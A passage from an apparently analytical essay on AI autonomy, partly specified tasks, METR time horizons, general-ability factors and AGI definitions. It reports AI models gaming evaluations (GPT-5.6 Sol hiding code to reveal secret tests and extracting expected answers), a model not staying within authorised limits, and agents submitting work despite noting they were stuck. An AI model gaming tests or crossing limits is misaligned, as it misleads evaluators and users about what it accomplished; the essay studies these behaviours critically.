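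Their own test has 70 text games with hidden rules and hidden winning conditions. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves start telling the truth when knights outnumber them. Many of the games include a practice area where the player can experiment without using up steps. The score doesn't penalise exploration within the step limit.

Battleday and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with full instructions, a comparison that ARC-AGI-3 lacks. They gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on how to play. The model won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules, and it almost stopped using the practice area. This is unusually clear evidence that the difficulty was in working out the rules and the winning condition rather than in playing the games.

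The strongest model in the basic harness, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games without the rules. At least one person beat every game on a first attempt, so some people can make these discoveries. But the researchers recruited keen puzzle-solvers, some of whom played for over an hour with pen and paper, and didn't measure how an ordinary player would do.

A harness that helps on one test doesn't always help on another. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when it ran inside a product called Prime Agent. On the hardest 20 DiG-bench games, the same combination did no better than Claude Opus 5 in the basic harness. The 95.5% score therefore isn't a reliable measure of how well the system discovers rules in general.

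### Open research questions

A game's designer knows its hidden answer, but in research the answer may be unknown to everyone, and choosing what would count as progress is part of the work. Kirgis and colleagues studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central question of each of two good but unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors then graded the results.

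The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. The agents evidently didn't need detailed instructions to write the programs and run the experiments, but they had trouble with other parts of the research.

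Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own approach to each question, which might have made them hard to please. The study also doesn't separate the effect of missing information from the difficulty of the task itself. Doing so would require another test in which agents are given each paper's hypothesis and a plan of the experiments.

### Limits that nobody mentions

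An agent can fill every other gap in a task correctly and still do something its user would never have allowed. Tests that score only the finished work may count this as a success. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, partly because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

A model that fails in this way may not have recognised the limit, or it may have recognised it and carried on, so the failure alone doesn't show that the model is bad at interpreting vague instructions. Stating the limit explicitly helps to distinguish the two cases. If the model then stays within the limit, it had probably failed to infer it before. Better inference won't solve the problem if the model still crosses a limit it has been told about.

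### Missing ability, missing context or a habit of guessing

The easiest way to see whether a model guesses out of habit is to change only how strongly it is encouraged to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a mix of full and vague reports, with three versions of the instructions. In the neutral version, agents were told they could ask if something was unclear. In the strongest, they were told that their success depended on having all the relevant details.

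| Model | Vague reports on which it failed to ask (neutral / moderate / strong encouragement) | Full reports on which it asked needlessly (neutral / moderate / strong encouragement) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 42% / 18% | 8% / 10% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 9% / 10% | 0% / 24% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 9% / 6% | 46% / 95% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

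With moderate encouragement to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from missing four in five vague reports to missing about one in eleven, so it must already have been able to recognise most of them. Llama 3.1 70B also asked much more often, but it asked about nearly every report, which didn't show that it could tell a vague report from a full one. Qwen 3 Coder didn't ask at all, so its ability is unknown.

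Training can change the habit too. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 tasks from one domain, rewarding questions about a real blocker and penalising irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions on 30 new tasks and completed more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it can't resolve alone. That may be right, but both domains involve writing code, and the researchers inserted the gaps in both by the same method. A test on legal or medical requests would give better evidence of whether the skill is general.

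Models sometimes notice a gap in a task and proceed anyway. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work. The GPT models more often acted confidently on a false belief and rarely used the option to ask. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that operate everyday apps and do simulated household tasks. These agents treated gathering information as optional whenever they were confident enough, even if their confidence had little to do with the actual situation.

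This is partly a habit and partly a lack of ability. A model that is equally confident in its right and wrong guesses will make mistakes even if it is willing to ask.

Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating ability, because the agent could always find the missing facts. They told agents either to carry out the instruction exactly as written or to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. Treating it as evidence raised the share of requirements that the leading models met at the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points, so a model's approach to an instruction matters a great deal. But few users would ask for strict literalness, so the gain over a model's ordinary behaviour may be smaller. Even with the better approach, the models met far fewer requirements than they did with full instructions. Making them write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any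 of the three models that the researchers tried it on.

The researchers also examined 100 failed runs. In 25 of them, the agent made up a rule when the project documented a different one. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem, but never fixed it. Only five failed mainly because the agent never made the decisive check. The agents rarely failed for lack of information, since they usually had the evidence or could easily have opened it.

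The models' responses to complaints show a similar pattern. After the simulated user reported a fault, the leading models still hadn't met 40% of the relevant requirements after two more submissions. Given the full instruction, the same models met 84% of those requirements. They could follow a stated rule but often couldn't infer it from a symptom. For example, an agent told that one customer had paid twice might refund that customer without fixing the fault that caused the double payment.

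Failures like these are stronger evidence against general intelligence than a reluctance to ask is. If a system starts asking after a sentence of encouragement or 120 training tasks, its earlier reluctance is weak evidence about the range of tasks it could learn. Working out a rule from its consequences is a way of learning, and a system that often can't do it will depend on people to tell it the rules of each new job.

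## Whether autonomy and general ability go together in people and in AI models

Employers also want to know, before hiring someone, whether that person will work out the rules of a new job or need them explained. Many use tests of general cognitive ability to help them decide. If these tests predict performance best in jobs that leave the most for workers to work out themselves, then general ability and the ability to fill gaps in instructions probably go together in people.

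The tests rely on a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as completing patterns, tend to do well on others, such as number problems. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and the common factor behind it *g* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019, *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*).

### Test scores and complex jobs

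In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known summary of how well such tests predict job performance. Their figures for jobs of different complexity came from more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The last column of the table is calculated from the correlation, on the assumption that test scores and performance jointly follow a bell curve.

| Type of job | Correlation between test score and performance | Chance that someone with an above-average score performs above average |
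|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 | 70% |
| Complex technical | 0.56 | 69% |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 | 67% |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 | 63% |
| Unskilled | 0.23 | 57% |

Linda Gottfredson argued in *Why g Matters* (1997) that complexity makes general ability useful at work. She drew on an analysis of petrochemical industry jobs, where the main signs that a job needed judgment included dealing with unexpected situations and learning new procedures quickly. These are similar to filling gaps in a partly specified task. But the analysis recorded what people thought the jobs required, not how well workers coped with vague instructions.

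The correlations in the table are also higher than the ones researchers observed. Employers tend to hire the applicants with better scores, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores do, and this lowers the correlation among employees. Researchers correct for it with the formula

$$r_c = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation among employees and $u$ is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. If $r$ is 0.30 and $u$ is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.43.

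In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much. Many studies had tested people already in the job, often at companies that hadn't used the test to hire them, so the spread of scores had probably narrowed very little. Sackett and colleagues reduced the overall estimate from 0.51 to 0.31. In a 2024 analysis of only studies from this century, it was 0.22.

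The ranking of jobs may still be right. For any given $u$, the formula turns a higher observed correlation into a higher corrected one, so overcorrecting every group with the same $u$ would not change their order. But employers may select more strictly for complex jobs, and the groups would then need different corrections. The ranking also depends heavily on decades-old studies by a single American government agency.

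These studies can't test the necessity claim, because all the employees had general intelligence in the sense used here, though to different degrees. Even someone with a low test score can learn to cook, drive, look after a child and do many jobs that didn't exist when they were born. At most, the studies give modest support to the proxy claim among people.

### Running a simulated town

Employers seldom record how much their instructions leave open, but psychologists can control this in a simulation. In the best-known early study, Dietrich Dörner and colleagues asked 48 people to each act as mayor of Lohhausen, a small simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, and told them only to look after the town's wellbeing. The mayors' success was almost uncorrelated with their intelligence test scores.

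Wiebke Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer had participants run a simulated business called the Tailorshop, where they bought material, set prices and hired workers. Scores on reasoning tests predicted success when participants had a diagram of how the variables affected one another, but not when they had less context and had to discover these relationships themselves.

Later researchers doubted that the original researchers had measured success well, so the finding may not be a serious problem for the proxy claim. If the goal is a town's wellbeing, for example, one mayor might build up savings while another spends them on housing, and their scores depend on which choice the researcher prefers. Studies with clearer goals and more reliable scoring found stronger links. In 2015 Matthias Stadler and colleagues combined 47 studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex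 problem solving, so each accounts for about 19% of the variation in the other.

The correlation was highest for tests made up of several small artificial systems. These tests usually tell participants what state to aim for, so the stronger correlation came partly from specifying the goal. The 0.43 correlation is good evidence that intelligence helps people discover how an unfamiliar system works, but weaker evidence that it helps them work out what somebody else would count as success.

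Detlev Leutner found that the correlation between intelligence and success in a simulation first rose and then fell as participants learned more about the subject. This may be because someone who knows nothing about farming has too little to reason from, while an experienced farmer hardly needs to reason. The experienced farmer is like the worker in the earlier example, who has sped up a hundred checkout pages and fills every gap from habit.

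### Jaques's time-span of discretion

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who studied the Glacier Metal Company in London in the 1950s, divided each job into a prescribed part, where the worker has no choice, and a discretionary part, where the worker must use judgment. He ranked jobs by their time-span of discretion, which was the longest a worker could go on using slightly poor judgment before the manager could be sure of it.

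Somebody checks a shop packer's parcels the same afternoon, so the packer's time-span is a few hours. A buyer who chooses the winter stock in June may have a time-span of eight months, because nobody will know whether the choices were good until the season ends. Jaques believed that jobs fall into natural levels, with boundaries at time-spans of three months, one year, two years, five years, ten years and twenty years.

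He also claimed that people agree on what pay would be fair for a given time-span, whatever the job. Roy Richardson tested this at the American company Honeywell and in 1971 reported a correlation of 0.86 between time-span and the pay managers thought fair. Critics, including the sociologist Alan Fox, doubted that one number could represent all the responsibility in a job.

A long time-span may only mean that the results come slowly. A forester can wait forty years to learn whether planting oaks was a good idea, while an air traffic controller makes much harder decisions and sees the results within minutes. Time-span also describes the job rather than the person doing it, and partly measures how much autonomy that person is allowed. If a manager starts checking the packer's parcels only at the end of the month, the packer's time-span gets longer, but the packer doesn't become more capable.

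Jaques did think that each person has a time-horizon, the longest period over which they can plan and carry out work, and that it grows with age at a predictable rate. If he was right, autonomy and general ability would be very closely connected in people. However, much of the evidence for his view came from Jaques and his associates.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses nearly the same term for AI models but measures something different. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. The researchers had skilled professionals attempt most of them and averaged the times of the successful attempts. They estimated the times for 21 tasks nobody had done under timed conditions.

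They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $p$ is the agent's chance of success, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

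An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.86, using natural logarithms, would complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Ord's constant-risk model would give only 6% for the four-hour tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so a model could complete some long tasks while failing many ones of moderate length.

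The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not the agent, and an agent's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

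A model's horizon also differs between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. A model with a one-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of about a minute for clicking through menus.

METR designed its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. A long horizon therefore shows mainly that a model can complete difficult tasks whose instructions have few gaps.

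Kwa and colleagues also tested the models on some real jobs from METR's software projects, which they hadn't prepared in this way. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the software's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. This suggests that the models, like the contractors, lacked context that the maintainers had.

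### What METR means by messiness

To see how much tidy tasks flatter the models, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Each factor is either present or absent, so a task's score can range from 0 to 16. Three of the factors correspond closely to the gaps described earlier:

- **The scoring isn't fully explicit.** The agent doesn't know, for instance, how much speed counts against accuracy. This is a gap in the standard of success.
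- **The result has to be useful beyond the stated conditions.** A request for a small, accurate model doesn't mention speed, but a model that takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word would be useless. This is an unstated limit.
- **The agent has to gather information that it couldn't be expected to know.** This is a gap in context.

Most of the other messiness factors make a task harder without leaving anything unspecified. They include working against an opponent, coordinating several things in real time, and the risk of a mistake that can't be undone. Messiness is therefore much broader than partial specification.

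Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. The tasks averaged only 3.2 messiness points, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, so assuming the same drop per point for such a task would be guesswork.

Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This counts against the idea that models were improving only at clean tasks, though even the messier tasks were much cleaner than most jobs.

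The researchers chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the penalty may not apply to later ones. It can also be hard to predict which details will make a task harder for a model. In one task, an agent had to find a fact in "the AR report" in a collection of files. The researchers made a messier version by scrambling the file names and telling the agent only that the answer was in one of the files. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer instruction led it to search more widely.

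### Why the horizon has become hard to read

This kind of measurement needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and few such tasks remain for the best models. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January contained 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours measured on this suite is unreliable.

Another problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. For example, the model hid code in its trial submissions on one task to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

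| How METR treats an attempt that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting those attempts as failures probably underestimates what the model could do without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

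The right choice depends on what one wants to measure. For task autonomy, the usual practice seems best, because a shop owner who asks for a faster page and receives a rigged speed test has not received what they wanted. The choice is less clear for general ability, since finding a flaw in an unfamiliar test may itself take considerable skill. A model that cheats can therefore score differently on the two measures.

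The human times are uncertain as well. METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

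But a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

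METR's newest tests include more open-ended work. In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that models were still weaker at judgment tasks than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

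These results are more relevant to the necessity claim than a longer time horizon on well-specified software tasks would be, because designing a useful evaluation requires a model to decide what is worth measuring, which the instruction doesn't specify. However, the task also depends on the taste of METR's researchers, who know much more than the model about what they need.

### Counting steps instead of hours

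Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object that human time mixes up the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who do it. They measure a task's complexity by its number of steps instead. A language model groups an agent's individual clicks and commands into meaningful steps, such as "edit the layout", and the number of the smallest such steps is the task's complexity, $k$. If $SR(k)$ is the agent's success rate at that complexity and $H$ is the success rate that the user requires, then

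$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \ge H\}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 97% of one-step tasks, 92% of two-step tasks, 83% of three-step tasks and 64% of four-step tasks. Its autonomy is 3 if the user requires an 80% success rate, and 2 if the user requires 90%. The agent could do the four-step tasks more reliably if somebody divided them up, but that person would then be doing part of the planning.

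Counting steps avoids the problem of slow and fast workers, but it has its own weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues checked the measure with a language model, the model rated the task with one more step as more complex in only 83% of comparisons. The measure also doesn't account for how the steps depend on one another or how uncertain the situation is. "Choose a name for the shop" might take one step and "resize these six pictures" six, although the first leaves far more open.

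Researchers can calculate autonomy separately for each kind of work, as Wang and colleagues did with the records of agents on 43 benchmarks. Agents managed relatively complex design tasks, but in software engineering their success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. They were better at self-contained mental work than at finding information or working with other people, both of which workers must do when an instruction is incomplete.

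Outside computing, business and office work, few benchmark tasks had more than six steps, so we can't tell from these benchmarks how autonomous agents are in most occupations. Computing and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of employment in the United States but dominate the benchmarks. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it. This gap matters for all three claims because running a business is one of the least specified jobs.

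### Successes that needed help

In ordinary use, a task may count as a success even if a person helped. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention. If agents succeeded at a hypothetical 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help, and using the success rate to measure autonomy would overestimate it by more than a factor of two.

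The figure doesn't distinguish between the kinds of help the agents needed. Some researchers may have corrected a bug, which made up for an agent's lack of skill. Others may have explained what the experiment was for, which supplied information missing from the task description. Others may only have granted access to a computer. Only the first two kinds of help show a lack of task autonomy, and only the second specifically concerns partly specified tasks.

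In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate how much models can do at work. From June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. This is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating, but employees may also give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

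Anthropic's models are another example of ability advancing faster than independent work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent more than two months examining the company's data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier rate, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that the models had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR cautioned that its estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

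### One general factor and a smaller one

For the proxy claim, researchers need a measure of general ability to compare with autonomy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most widely used. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

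$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

This is almost the same curve as METR's, but the difficulties come from the models' results instead of from how long tasks take people. A model gets a high capability score by doing well on benchmarks where other models do poorly. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

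The index works well only if benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

METR's horizons follow the same pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used individual benchmarks to predict them, and a single benchmark typically accounted for 62% of the variation between models. The paper's combined capability score predicted them better. This looks like good support for the proxy claim, although no benchmark shared more than 13 models with METR's data.

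Factor analysis looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain many test results. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component accounted for most of the differences between about a hundred language models on standard tests. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from tests in which it only answered questions, so for those models, at least, question-answering scores were a good guide to agent performance.

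Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis in 2025 with more varied benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored highly on it if they did well at office tasks, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, but relatively badly at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics.

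Anthropic's models scored highest on this second component, hence the title, and GPT-5 had one of the lowest scores. The component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so it measures whether a model is better or worse at agentic work than its general capability would suggest. If the component is real, two models with equal general capability can differ in autonomy, and the proxy claim holds only approximately.

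The number of factors found depends on the choice of tests and models. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that in 2023 one team found three factors in language models, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another researcher found only one. Most benchmarks also state their tasks clearly, so few of them would measure the ability to fill gaps in a task. These analyses could therefore all miss a separate factor for that ability.

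### Why the correlation may mislead

AI models have improved in almost every way since 2019, including in their autonomy and the range of tasks they can do. Any two things that improve over the same years will correlate, whether or not one depends on the other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations for this reason, and gives METR's time horizons as an example.

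The invented scores below show how strong the effect can be.

| Year | Model | General ability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | B | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | D | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | E | 30 | 32 |
| 3 | F | 32 | 30 |

Across all six models, the correlation between general ability and autonomy is 0.97. But within each year, the model with more general ability has less autonomy, so someone choosing between this year's models would do better to ignore the overall correlation.

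General ability is still a useful proxy for autonomy when comparing models from different years, because a proxy only has to be good evidence. If a model has a general ability of 30, you can infer that its autonomy is far above 10, even if its release date explains both. The proxy becomes doubtful when comparing models from the same year, or when predicting what will happen if developers change how they train models.

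Autonomy and general ability could rise together simply because customers want both and developers deliberately train for both. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the length of tasks that models can complete may have grown faster since 2024 because companies began rewarding models for completing tasks with many steps. The same companies were also working to improve models' mathematics, knowledge and vision.

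Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at everything only because developers do all of that work.

The agentic component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries also supports it, though such training could have wide benefits too. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that nobody has trained them to do. If their scores still followed general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. Such a test is difficult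 for outsiders to design because they don't know what the models were trained on.

A more direct test would be to train copies of one model only on long tasks in a single domain and see whether they improved in other domains. Trinh and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they trained a model to ask better questions about database tasks and its questions about programming also improved. A similar result across law, cooking and shopkeeping would be much stronger evidence for a deep connection than another year of rising scores.

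### Must generality grow with capability?

Hernández-Orallo asked a related question about machines in general: can AI systems become more powerful without becoming more general? Capability and generality are separate quantities, as the first section explained, but they can't vary independently at the extremes. If each task counts simply as a success or a failure, and a system succeeds on a share $p$ of them, the variance of its results is

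$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the system succeeds on half the tasks and about 0.05 when it succeeds on 95%. The performance of a system that can do nearly everything can't vary much across tasks, so the question is mainly about systems with intermediate success rates.

Spearman found that different abilities were less closely correlated in more able people. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal-ability group. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and they still dispute it. More able people may find many of the questions too easy to need much thought, and their scores often vary less, which would lower the correlations anyway. When two researchers gave the more able group harder questions, the effect disappeared.

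Hernández-Orallo looked for the same effect in the results of a 2015 competition meant to reward general game-playing, in which programs played video games they hadn't seen before. The data covered 23 programs on 245 tasks (49 games with five levels each). If the best programs had won through general ability, those that did well on one game should have done well on most others. But the average correlation between tasks was only 0.11, which suggests that the leading programs were not really general players.

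Hernández-Orallo found no sign of diminishing returns either. In tests that matched harder tasks with more capable programs, the correlations seemed to rise slightly with ability, but most of the trends were too uncertain to support a conclusion. A second experiment used 256 very simple, randomly generated programs in 256 artificial worlds. The average correlation was 0.004, and it rose by a tiny but statistically significant amount among the more capable programs.

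Hernández-Orallo hypothesized that generality might increase with ability in machines if the tests were difficult enough. The competition's programs were too weak to show whether this is true. Today's language models have much higher correlations between tests, which fits the hypothesis, but their designs and training data are also far more similar than those of the competition's programs.

The results show that not every group of problem-solvers has a strong general factor. Psychologists found one in people, who have similar brains and upbringings, and Epoch AI found one in language models. Neither finding guarantees that a differently built system that works well on its own will also be good at other things. Hernández-Orallo notes that AI systems can get good scores on human IQ tests by specialising in them, so a score that predicts a person's wider abilities may predict little about a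 machine's.

Hernández-Orallo therefore recommended testing for generality with a wide range of simple tasks, and making the tasks harder only once systems show some general competence. Developers who start with one very hard task tend to build a specialised system, as they did with Go.

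## How AGI definitions and assessments treat autonomy

Definitions of AGI differ on how much autonomy matters. Some make it part of what AGI means, as Goertzel and Pennachin did in 2007. Others grade it on a separate scale, or leave it out and measure only abilities. Anyone who tests a system on a wide range of tasks also has to decide whether people may intervene while it works.

### Definitions that require autonomy

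OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" could refer to what a system can do alone or to what people let it do alone. Suppose a coding agent could run an entire business on its own, but the owner insists on approving every step. The charter leaves open whether this agent is AGI.

The charter's wording matters because OpenAI also promises in it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The promise apparently wouldn't apply if the rival were about to build a system that gives brilliant advice but can't work alone, because that system wouldn't be AGI under the charter's definition.

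The adviser would probably count as AGI under another of OpenAI's definitions. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy. The more recent *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the company's aim that AGI should benefit everyone but does not define AGI. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a German news report, interprets these principles as a shift of attention from the future to the present.

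In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AGI as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His main concern is that a system with all three properties would be much harder to control than one that lacks any of them, which can still be a powerful tool that people direct. He therefore wants developers who combine all three to face strict liability, which means paying for any harm they cause even if they were careful.

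That is a sensible use for a definition, as long as autonomy means what a system is able to do. If it meant what the system is permitted to do, a developer could avoid the liability by requiring a person to approve each action, and the same model would count as AGI once someone removed that requirement.

### Morris and colleagues' two scales

Researchers at Google DeepMind gave autonomy its own scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by its subtitle, *Levels of AGI*, examined nine earlier accounts of AGI and proposed six principles for a good definition:

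- It should describe what a system can do, not how the system does it.
- It should cover both generality and performance.
- It should require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, which involve knowledge of one's own thinking, but not physical tasks.
- It should ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
- It should rely on tasks that people value in real life.
- It should describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the destination.

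Under Morris and colleagues' fourth principle, whether a system counts as AGI doesn't depend on whether it is allowed to be used, since a company may hold back a capable system for legal or ethical reasons. They object to the definition in OpenAI's charter partly on this ground, because a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it. Their other objection is that some tasks that require intelligence, such as making art, may have no clear price.

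The first table in "Levels of AGI" grades AI systems on performance and generality. Its examples date from September 2023, and it places no public system of that time above the first level of AGI.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
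| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system has to reach the stated level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues think the "Competent AGI" level best matches what most people have meant by AGI.

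Their second table grades autonomy by how people and AI divide the work. For each arrangement, the fourth column lists the levels from the first table at which they expect it to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Level needed | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | None that is new |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Using a grammar checker | Possible with Emerging Narrow AI, likely with Competent Narrow AI | People lose skills |
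| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Possible with Competent Narrow AI, likely with Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | People trust it too much |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Possible with Emerging AGI, likely with Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | People treat it as human |
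| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to work out how proteins fold | Possible with Exceptional Narrow AI, likely with Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Likely with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | The AI pursues the wrong aims |

Morris and colleagues rate capability and autonomy on separate scales because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but not necessarily desirable. A learner driver, for example, needs to practise in a car that doesn't drive itself, however good self-driving cars become. The risks also depend on both capability and autonomy, so a regulator needs to know how capable a system is and how people use it. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy mostly as a feature of the arrangement between an agent and its user,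 whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a property of the agent.

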